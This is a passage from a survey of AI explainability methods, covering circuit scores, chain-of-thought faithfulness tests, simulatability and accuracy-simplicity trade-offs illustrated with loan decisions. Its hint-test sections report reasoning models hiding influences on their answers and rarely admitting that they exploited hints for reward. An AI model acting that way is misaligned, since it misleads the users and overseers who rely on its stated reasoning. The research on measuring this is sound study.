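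Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node, and that feature gets 80 percent of its input from the prompt and 20 percent from another error node. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

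The published figures are close to this example, with a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. An older type of stand-in had a similar completeness score of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37. It needs more steps to get from prompt to output, and small gaps at each step add up.

A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the less important nodes and count them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, this had the following effect:

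| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers also publish simplified diagrams, which they did not score. These diagrams leave out still more, including parts the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting.

High scores would still leave two gaps. First, the graphs take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, probably because it acted by directing attention. For the sentence about Mary and John, such a graph would not explain why the name movers attend to "Mary", and that explanation is the main achievement of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

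Second, the scores describe the stand-in, which may reach the same output as the real model by a different route. In one example, an older stand-in passed the idea of Copenhagen through a chain of seven steps, while the newer one used a single step. The single step is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the real model uses the chain. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes inside both the real model and the stand-in. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. They therefore treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test on the real model.

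### Whether a mechanism is a deep explanation

Faithfulness, completeness and size cannot settle every disagreement between explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two studies of the same task that proposed plausible but incompatible mechanisms. To help researchers choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence.

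They rate clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs by how well each method takes the virtues into account. Clustering groups inputs or internal activity and treats the members of each group as alike. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the model's accuracy. A better explanation allows a stronger guarantee with a shorter proof, though nobody yet knows how to make this work for large models. The table gives four of the ratings.

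| Virtue | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces causes step by step | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Makes testable predictions | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Unifies separate observations | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Appeals to general laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they define most of the virtues mathematically. Co-explanation, for example, is how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one by one:

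co-explanation = log (probability of all the observations together ÷ product of their separate probabilities)

Suppose an explanation predicts that a model has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at each of two tasks. If the explanation attributes both tasks to one mechanism, so that the model succeeds at both or neither, the chance of succeeding at both is also 0.5, and co-explanation is log (0.5 ÷ 0.25) = log 2. If the explanation describes two unrelated circuits, that chance is 0.25 and co-explanation is log 1 = 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuits weak on co-explanation because researchers usually study them one at a time. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved.

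Woodward and Buijsman use "depth" to mean how widely a generalisation holds, which is close to the virtues that circuits lack. A mechanism is not automatically deep by that standard. The list of 26 heads applies to one type of sentence in one model, and a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium suggested that its heads behave in a more complicated way. The procedure of discarding the repeated name is more general, since another model could follow it with different heads. But it doesn't determine which name to choose when both are repeated, and GPT-2 small still chose correctly 77 percent of the time in that case. The circuit is also not deep in Sheh and Monteath's sense because, apart from the guess about dropout, it includes no account of how training produced the heads.

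A mechanism can add depth to an explanation when it recurs across tasks. Induction heads are the best candidate, because models reuse them for many tasks. They normally find an earlier occurrence of the current word and promote the word that followed it. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the circuits from every frequency band shared nearly all of this machinery. But this account has exceptions. In the sentence about Mary and John, it predicts that induction heads will promote "went" after the second "John", but their main contribution to the circuit is to pass on the position of the first "John".

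## Explanations that language models write about their own answers

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is much easier than finding a circuit, which requires access to the network's internals and many runs of the model. The reply is usually fluent. Some models write an explanation after answering, while reasoning models write out a reasoning trace before answering. In both cases, the same model generates the explanation and the answer, and the explanation can be incomplete or wrong.

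A language model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, because the influence does not have to pass through the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. In the first, the prompt shapes the written reasoning, which determines the answer. In the second, the prompt affects the answer directly, so the answer can change while the reasoning stays almost the same.

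Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and one application contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model refuses the loan and cites two missed payments, but it would have approved the same application without the note. The missed payments are real and may have counted against the applicant, but the explanation omits the note that changed the decision.

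### Planting a hint and looking for it

Researchers create such cases on purpose to measure how often this happens:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint in those cases.

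If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 25 percent. The other 60 cases don't count because the hint did not change the answer.

Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which summarises the study, adds that reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the rates only modestly. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

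Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always favoured a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The overall rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The table compares Claude's judgements with those of a second procedure, which searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent the remaining cases to three other language models.

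| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader's key | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search and the judge disagree most about hints attributed to a professor. If a model's reasoning mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds, the word search counts it as an acknowledgement, while a judge may decide that the reasoning did not rely on the hint. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the definition behind it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints,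 a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the higher score is not evidence that models have improved.

How comprehensive an explanation is also depends on which text people read. In a keyword search, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A user who sees only the final answer gets a much less comprehensive explanation than a developer who reads the trace.

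Some apparent omissions may be coincidences. The hint about an earlier answer seemed to work in only 650 of 5,976 runs. Each question had three other options, so if answers had changed for unrelated reasons in 6 percent of runs, about a third of those changes would have landed on the hinted option. The hint would then have had no influence in about 120 of the 650 runs, and reasoning that didn't mention it would have omitted nothing. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a random error is unlikely to match the hint, and by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without it.

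### Hints in emails and files

A model that works as an assistant may pick up hints from documents as well as from the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this in 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each prompt combined a task, such as one about a county vote on resettling refugees, with evidence of a person's outlook, such as liberal or conservative. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

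The test required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the person's outlook, so a mention alone did not count. Every model stated this less often when it had to infer the outlook from raw material, and less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap between the message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Failure to understand the evidence is an unlikely cause, because each of the 11 models tested identified the right side more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

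Gema and colleagues also report how often a model follows the evidence without stating it, as a share of all cases:

unstated influence = share of answers that follow the evidence × (1 − share of those that state it)

If half of a model's answers follow the evidence and the reasoning mentions this in 60 percent of those, the influence goes unmentioned in 20 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). A model that rarely mentions the influence may still score well if it is rarely influenced. The measure is imperfect because an answer can match a person's outlook by chance. The researchers reduced this risk by using only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the evidence.

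### What an omitted hint shows

The hint test measures comprehensiveness directly, but only for one influence on the answer. The researcher already knows that influence and checks whether the explanation includes it, whereas ERASER's comprehensiveness score infers gaps from the model's remaining confidence. An explanation that passes the hint test may still omit every other influence.

An explanation that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but not necessarily false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to an answer, and the reasons the model then writes down might also affect its choice. The paper also warns that searching the text for a hint can mislead, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning.

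### Predicting the answers to related questions

Another test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. They point out that language models learn to imitate people's explanations of human decisions, and such explanations may not describe how the models reach their own answers.

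In one example, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that few people in Morocco eat pork. This was a reasonable explanation of the situation in Morocco, but it was misleading about how GPT-4 answers related questions. A reader would expect GPT-4 to agree that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered "no".

The test has two scores. Both use only related questions for which the explanation implies an answer:

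- precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer ÷ all such questions
- generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" The table compares two explanations it might give, using invented answers.

| Explanation | Related questions | Model's answers | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All birds can fly" | Can sparrows fly? Can penguins fly? Can ostriches fly? | Yes, no, no | 0.33 | 0.67 |
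| "All eagles can fly" | Can bald eagles fly? Can golden eagles fly? Can sea eagles fly? | Yes, yes, yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Similarity is the number of words two questions share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring "can". "Sparrows fly" and "penguins fly" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 0.33 and the generality is 0.67. "Bald eagles fly" and "golden eagles fly" share two words out of four, so their similarity is 0.50.

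Generality is meant to measure breadth, the part of explanatory depth that concerns how many cases an explanation covers. It does so only roughly, because rewording the questions would raise the score without covering a new case. Neither score measures contrast. Woodward's definition requires an explanation to include a change that would produce a different answer, in this case "no", but both explanations in the table imply only the answer "yes".

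Chen and colleagues had people infer the answers for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4's. Explanations written before the answer were about as precise as those written after it. Precision had almost no correlation with generality or with plausibility (0.01 for plausibility), which other people rated by judging whether the explanation was correct and coherent. Each precision score came from only about six usable questions, so noise might hide a modest relationship. Still, the result gives little reason to think that training models to write explanations people like will make those explanations more informative about the models.

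### Whether the explanation adds anything

A reader might have predicted a model's answers without its explanation, so high precision does not prove that the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without GPT-4's explanations. The accuracy of 28 participants rose from 61.4 percent without explanations to 63.4 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

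Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Persuasive but irrelevant details sometimes misled people. One participant read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

Language models that stood in for the human readers gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. Testing with language models instead of people may therefore exaggerate how much explanations help people.

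*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to behaviour that nobody planted. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected responses, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to give the range of a function that adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9. In 26 of 30 responses, it answered 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the names had misled the model.

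CHIVE produces claims such as "renaming the inputs would change the answer", and another language model judges which are true. Karvonen and colleagues gave this judge three tools for reading the internal activity of the model that gave the answer, but none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. One tool's output included that link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Buijsman found a similar gap in heatmaps.

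Results from tests with planted hints may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts on training models to explain themselves, in which a method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

### Rating explanations on several scales

It takes less work to ask people what they think of an explanation. Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, a study of distillation, in which a large "teacher" model generates training data for a small "student" model. The teacher wrote explanations for common-sense questions. For some students, it also criticised and revised its explanations before the student was trained on them.

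The researchers had 117 people each rate 12 explanations, three from each of four students, on five qualities:

- plausibility: the explanation is sound and reasonable;
- understandability: it is clear and unambiguous;
- completeness: it has relevant information at the right level of detail;
- satisfaction: users feel they understand the system well enough;
- contrastiveness: it justifies one prediction over another.

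The students' ratings differed significantly only in completeness and contrastiveness. The student trained on revised explanations, using a combination of two training methods, had the highest average on both. The effects were small. A randomly chosen explanation from this student has about a 60 percent chance of being rated more contrastive than a randomly chosen one from the weakest student, counting ties as half. Revision also lowered the accuracy of the larger version of this student by 2.2 percentage points.

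The results suggest that these two ratings measure something besides general approval, but not that people can tell completeness and contrastiveness apart, since the same student did best on both. They also don't show that its explanations were more comprehensive in the sense of covering more of what influenced the answer. Faithfulness was not one of the five qualities participants rated, and they saw only the question, the answer and the explanation, so they could judge whether relevant considerations seemed to be missing, but not which ones the model had used.

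*Rubrik's Cube*, by Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), presents a rubric with eight criteria, ranging from grammar to plausibility. It excludes fidelity because fidelity concerns the internal workings of AI models, and the researchers wanted a rubric for explanations in general. An explanation can therefore be labelled "good" while misdescribing the model.

### Eight ratings from a language model

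*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) did include faithfulness, but used a language model, GPT-5.4, instead of human raters. GPT-5.4 rated explanations that five methods, including SHAP and LIME, produced for models that make predictions from tables of data. For each explanation, it took the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user, and gave eight scores from 1 to 7.

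Some of the eight scores measure overlapping qualities. Clarity, simplicity and interpretability were strongly correlated, and so were faithfulness and transparency. Actionability (help in deciding what to do) was more weakly related to the rest. The scores may reflect three broad impressions: how easy the explanation is to follow, how well it seems to reveal the model, and how useful it is for acting. Three is only a guess, because the study did not test how many underlying qualities would account for the scores.

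The role GPT-5.4 played accounted for 71 percent of the variation in simplicity scores but only 7 percent in faithfulness scores. The explanation method accounted for 87 percent of the variation in faithfulness scores. GPT-5.4 had been told which method produced each explanation, so its faithfulness scores may reflect the method's reputation rather than the explanation itself.

A comparison with a deletion test supports this suspicion. GPT-5.4's faithfulness scores correlated at only −0.13 with the test's results, in which a larger change in the model's output should indicate a more faithful explanation. The scores correlated at up to 0.75 with stability, which measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is poor evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always gave the same wrong explanation would be perfectly stable. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues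 add that the correlation with stability may arise partly because SHAP scored higher than LIME on both stability and faithfulness.

GPT-5.4's scores also had a correlation of 0.69 with those of 48 people. This figure combines all eight qualities, so it could be high simply because the model and the people gave higher scores to the same qualities. The correlations for single qualities ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, but each is based on only four explanations, which is too few to be reliable.

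Ratings like these can identify confusing or badly written explanations, but there is little evidence that they can identify unfaithful ones. There is good reason to doubt that they can, because a trace that omits a decisive hint may read just as well as one that mentions it. Finding the omission requires running the model again without the hint.

### Conflicts between the qualities

*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explanation for language models, describes how faithfulness, plausibility, contrastivity and truthfulness (agreement with facts about the world) can conflict. The survey is conceptual, and other researchers have tested only some of these conflicts.

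The best-tested potential trade-off is between plausibility and faithfulness. Chen and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between the two, which means that a convincing explanation need not be informative about the model. It does not mean that making an explanation more convincing makes it less faithful, because such a trade-off would produce a negative correlation.

An explanation can also be true about the world but unfaithful to the model, as with the sandwich in Casablanca. This is only one example, and Chen and colleagues did not measure this conflict separately because their plausibility ratings combined factual correctness with coherence.

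Herrera also warns that contrastive explanations may be less clear, but the evidence for this is mixed. People in the maze study were often slower with contrastive explanations, but in the distillation study, the explanations from the most contrastive student model were not rated significantly less understandable. Herrera's other warning, that a faithful explanation may be impossible to follow, matches the conflict Räz described between factual and understandable explanations.

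Herrera's four qualities do not include comprehensiveness, but an example in the survey shows why they should. A lender's model refuses a loan, and the applicant asks for the reason from a system that explains decisions in ordinary language. Credit score contributed −0.35 to the result, income −0.25, existing debt −0.15 and length of employment +0.10. The system's reply covers credit score, income and employment but omits debt, which mattered more than employment. When the applicant asks about a higher income, the system replies that about $43,000 would probably lead to approval. The replies are plausible and contrastive, but they give the applicant no reason to ask about debt.

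## Trading simplicity against accuracy: limits and optimal curves

Leaving something out, as the lender's reply left out the applicant's debt, makes an explanation shorter but can also make it less accurate. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats this trade-off mathematically. For Rao, an explanation is a simpler model that takes the same inputs as the original and tries to give the same outputs. Two functions describe how well this can work:

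- the smallest error possible for an explanation of size k or less;
- the smallest size at which an explanation can have an error of d or less.

The curve of smallest error for each size limit k and the curve of smallest size for each error limit d contain the same information, because an error of at most d is achievable within size k exactly when k is at least the smallest size for d. The smallest error cannot rise as k grows, since a higher limit still allows all the smaller explanations.

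### Eight loan applicants

Suppose the lender raises its threshold from 40 to 50, and there are only eight kinds of applicant.

| Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2 | 0 | 40 | Refuse |
| 30,000 | 2 | 2 | 20 | Refuse |
| 30,000 | 6 | 0 | 60 | Approve |
| 30,000 | 6 | 2 | 40 | Refuse |
| 50,000 | 2 | 0 | 60 | Approve |
| 50,000 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Refuse |
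| 50,000 | 6 | 0 | 80 | Approve |
| 50,000 | 6 | 2 | 60 | Approve |

If size is the number of features an explanation uses, these are the best results at each size:

| Features | One of the best explanations | Applicants it gets right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse everyone | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | Approve incomes of 50,000 | 6 | 25% |
| 2 | Approve incomes of 50,000 with six years in the job | 6 | 25% |
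| 3 | Approve anyone with at least two of these: an income of 50,000, six years in the job, no missed payments | 8 | 0% |

Adding the second feature makes the explanation larger but no more accurate. Income and time in the job determine the decision for the four applicants for whom both are favourable or both are unfavourable. For the other four, the decision depends on missed payments, so an explanation that omits missed payments is right for only two of them.

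The table also gives the smallest size for each error. One feature is enough for someone willing to accept an error of 25 percent, but any lower limit, such as 10 percent, requires all three.

### Why a simpler explanation must err somewhere

Rao measures size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant.

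Rao's main theorem is that an explanation must give a different output from the model on at least one input if its Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant. The proof is by contradiction. If such an explanation matched the model on every input, its program would also compute the model. The model's shortest program could then be no longer than the explanation's, so the explanation would not be simpler.

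No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. The length of any program that reproduces the model is an upper limit, but ruling out every shorter program would require knowing what each one eventually outputs, and we can't always tell whether a program will ever stop. The number of settings in a network is also an unreliable guide to its complexity. If a network with a billion settings had learned exactly the lending rule, one line would explain its outputs perfectly.

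The theorem guarantees at least one wrong output, but it doesn't establish how many there are, how wrong they are or whether they affect anyone. "Approve incomes of 50,000" is wrong about two kinds of applicant: those with an income of 50,000, two years in the job and two missed payments, and those with an income of 30,000, six years and no missed payments. If, in practice, everyone who earns 50,000 has six years in the job and everyone who earns 30,000 has two, neither kind ever applies. The explanation's average error over actual applicants is then zero, although its worst-case error over all possible applicants is as large as it can be.

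The theorem also applies only to explanations that give an output for every input. It doesn't cover a statement like "The missed payments took away 20 points," which is about one applicant and so can be both short and entirely true.

Rao also argues that extra size brings diminishing returns, based on a proof that beyond some size each further bit reduces the error by no more than the previous one. But the error may already be zero at that size, so the proof doesn't establish diminishing returns for explanations short enough to read. In the loan example, the second feature corrects no decisions and the third corrects two.

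Another result concerns models whose output changes gradually with the input. One way to explain such a model is to divide each feature's range into equal steps and list the output at the centre of every cell. Halving the error takes twice as many steps per feature, which makes the list 8 times as long for three features and about a million times as long for 20. The length of this list is only an upper limit on the size an explanation needs. For example, a model that adds up 20 weighted features also changes gradually, but its 20 weights describe it exactly.

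### A limit for language models

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result for systems whose outputs involve chance. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output. Apart from small correction terms, their inequality is:

log loss + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

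All three quantities are in bits. The log loss is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the prompt. A completely faithful explanation, plus a code that picks out the right answer from the model's likely answers, amounts to such a program, so their combined length can't be less than the complexity. If the right answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's log loss is 100 bits, the explanation needs at least roughly 900 bits.

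A system that performs well in a complex environment therefore can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, rather than aiming for complete faithfulness. They leave the limits on partly faithful explanations to later work.

The inequality is a weak constraint when answers are short, and it rules out almost nothing for a one-word loan decision. A program can always print the answer, so the answer's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant.

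### Explaining one decision

An explanation of a single decision can be smaller than an explanation of the whole model. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe the same two problems for single decisions, minimising the error at a fixed size and minimising the size at a fixed error. The error is the share of people matching the applicant on the features named in the explanation who receive a different decision. In their example, six conditions guarantee an applicant's approval. Using only two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30 percent, gives an error of 2 percent.

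One of the eight applicants above, whom the lender refuses, has an income of 30,000, two years in the job and two missed payments. An empty rationale has an error of 50 percent, because the lender approves four of the eight. A rationale that cites only the two missed payments has an error of 25 percent, because the lender approves one of the four applicants who have them. The lender refuses everyone who has two missed payments and an income of 30,000, so these two features explain the refusal with no error. The second feature is worth including here, although it added nothing to an explanation of the whole rule.

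A rationale doesn't show whether a feature helped or hurt, so Koriche and colleagues extend the method to short weighted formulas. For a borrower with an interest rate of 8 percent, such a formula might show that a low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and a short credit history raised it by 11.

Finding the best formula for a neural network is intractable in general, so Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the average squared gap between the formula and the model on inputs similar to the applicant's. They prove that, with five features, the error they want to limit is at most 4.8 times this gap. The factor falls to 1.3 as the inputs cluster closer to the applicant. In their tests, the formulas had lower errors than LIME's and, unlike LIME's, always reproduced the model's output for the applicant.

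### Pareto-optimal explanations

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good in both accuracy and simplicity and better in one. An explanation is Pareto-optimal if no other explanation dominates it. In the loan example, the best explanations with zero, one and three features are Pareto-optimal, while every two-feature explanation is dominated by a one-feature explanation that is equally accurate. The Pareto-optimal explanations can be plotted as a curve that shows how much larger an explanation must be for each gain in accuracy.

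In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for small decision trees that imitate a model. They measure accuracy as the share of sampled inputs on which the tree and the model agree. Their explainability score is higher for smaller trees and for trees that use features the user prefers.

A smaller tree doesn't always score higher. In the AutoTaxi benchmark, the task is to predict whether an aircraft's perception system will work properly on a runway. Each tree can have up to five tests. Each unused test adds 5 points to the score, and each test on clouds, starting position or time of day adds 1, 3 or 4 points respectively. A tree that tests clouds once and position once scores 3 × 5 + 1 + 3 = 19. A larger tree that tests time once and position twice scores 2 × 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 20.

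Because finding every Pareto-optimal tree is slow, Joshi and colleagues adopt a weaker standard. The user sets a margin for each measure, and a tree is locally Pareto-optimal if no tree within both margins of it dominates it. Suppose a tree has an accuracy of 0.90 and an explainability of 14, and the margins are 0.02 and 5. A tree with the same explainability and an accuracy of 0.91 would disqualify it, but one with an accuracy of 0.95 would not, because the difference of 0.05 exceeds the 0.02 margin.

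Their algorithm, ALPO, works in two phases:

1. For half the available time, it searches for good trees. It builds each tree one test at a time, finishes it at random, scores it and returns to the most promising beginnings.
2. It then gives each of the best trees to a logic solver, which looks for a better tree within the margins. If the solver finds one, that tree replaces the original and the solver tries again. If the solver proves that none exists, ALPO confirms the tree as locally Pareto-optimal.

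When time runs out, ALPO returns the confirmed and unconfirmed trees separately. Joshi and colleagues prove that every confirmed tree is locally Pareto-optimal and that every unconfirmed tree is at least as good as some tree from the first phase.

One experiment compared ALPO, with a 20-minute limit, with an older method that finds the whole Pareto-optimal curve. On the two benchmarks where the older method finished, ALPO's first phase found 8 of the 12 Pareto-optimal points. On two larger benchmarks, the older method returned nothing, while ALPO returned at least four trees for each and confirmed two of them.

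The guarantee applies to accuracy on the sample, which only roughly indicates accuracy in general. The sample was only large enough to ensure, with 90 percent confidence, that measured accuracy was within 0.25 of the true value. In AutoTaxi, the solver improved one tree's accuracy from 0.916 to 0.918, or about one more correct answer in a sample of roughly 435.

### Measured curves

In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) plots fidelity against size for models that can give an item several labels, such as the moods of a piece of music. White's method, FLEX, gives each feature a positive or negative weight for each label. The table compares FLEX with decision trees that imitate the same models. A fidelity of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

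| Dataset | Trees at their best | Larger trees | FLEX with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (music) | 0.858 with about 3 features | 0.764 with about 20 | 0.969 |
| Yeast (genes) | 0.828 with about 6 features | 0.741 with about 50 | 0.964 |

FLEX's curve rises throughout, while the trees' curve peaks early and then falls. But White scored FLEX on the examples used to fit it, and the trees on new examples. FLEX's curve might also level off or fall on new examples, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

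The smallest possible error never rises with size, so the falling curve reflects a fault in how the larger trees were built. White attributes the fall to overfitting, in which a tree learns chance patterns in its training examples. Trees beyond the peak are not Pareto-optimal, since a smaller tree is more accurate. FLEX's advantage also appears mainly with more features than most people could take in. The methods were broadly competitive with five features or fewer, and FLEX matched or led the others on four of the five datasets only when about 20 or more features were used.

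Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, study models made of many decision trees that vote, some of them trained with random noise to protect personal data. To explain a decision, their method takes the trees that voted with the majority and keeps those that are Pareto-optimal on four objectives: high accuracy for the tree, a high share of cases covered by its rule, a high share of those cases it gets right, and a short rule. It then merges the conditions from all the trees it kept into one list.

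Without the added noise, precision was 66 to 82 percent for models with 10 trees and 39 to 79 percent for models with 100 or 1,000. Precision here seems to be the share of covered cases for which the explanation gives the right outcome, although the published formula divides by all cases. Larger models also had longer explanations but were hardly more accurate. On a credit card default dataset, accuracy was 78.2 percent with 10 trees and 77.7 percent with 1,000. Strong privacy protection lowered precision further.

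Allana and colleagues don't plot precision against length, and each number of trees produces a different model, so their results don't form a trade-off curve for any one model. The results do suggest that a developer can sometimes get shorter and more precise explanations by choosing a smaller model. Selecting Pareto-optimal trees doesn't guarantee that the merged list is Pareto-optimal, because merging adds conditions after the selection.

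### What the curves leave out

Curves of fidelity against size measure how widely a generalisation holds, which is one part of depth. An explanation that reproduces many decisions with few features is close to what Buijsman calls deep. An explanation doesn't score higher on these curves for describing the model's inner mechanism or its training, although curves for circuits, such as those in the MIB benchmark, do concern mechanism.

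They measure one kind of comprehensiveness, how much of the model's output an explanation accounts for, but not how many of the influences it names. The two-feature explanation of the lending rule names more influences than the one-feature explanation but scores the same. High fidelity also doesn't show that the model uses the named features. White found that, for one label in a dataset of emails, two classifiers shared none of their 20 most important features.

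Curves that trade simplicity against accuracy almost entirely leave out contrastiveness. The rule "Approve incomes of 50,000" correctly predicts the refusal of the applicant with an income of 30,000, two years in the job and two missed payments. But it wrongly implies that the same applicant would be approved with an income of 50,000. Averaging over all eight applicants hides this mistake.

Averages can hide other important errors. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), explanations matched the model markedly less well near the input they were meant to explain than across the wider neighbourhood, where most of the test points lay. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple stand-ins for a neural network could match its outputs closely while missing the gains in accuracy that were the reason for using it instead of a simpler model.

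### Choosing a point on the curve

Every Pareto-optimal explanation is a defensible compromise, so the curve alone can't settle which one to use. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) combines the two aims in a weighted sum, which for the loan example is:

cost = error + λ × number of features

Here λ is the extra error the user would accept to use one fewer feature. The three-feature explanation minimizes the sum if λ is below 0.125, the one-feature explanation if λ is between 0.125 and 0.25, and "refuse everyone" if λ is above 0.25. The sum makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to justify λ. Minimizing the sum can also miss Pareto-optimal explanations. If the best two-feature explanation had an error of 20 percent instead of 25, it would be Pareto-optimal, but it would not minimize the sum for any λ.

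A limit on size or error is often easier to defend. Koriche and colleagues base their size limit on psychological research suggesting people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. This is a reasonable starting point, although longer explanations mainly slowed people down in the experiments with alien diets and medicines. Allana and colleagues call for studies with people to find the right balance for their method.

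Rao would set the limits separately for each purpose, specifying which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what form the explanation may take. An auditor checking how the lender treats all eight kinds of applicant needs the three-feature explanation, because any smaller one misdescribes at least two kinds. The applicant with an income of 30,000, two years in the job and two missed payments needs only two features to understand the refusal, but all three to work out which changes would bring approval.

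## Explaining refused credit under European and American law

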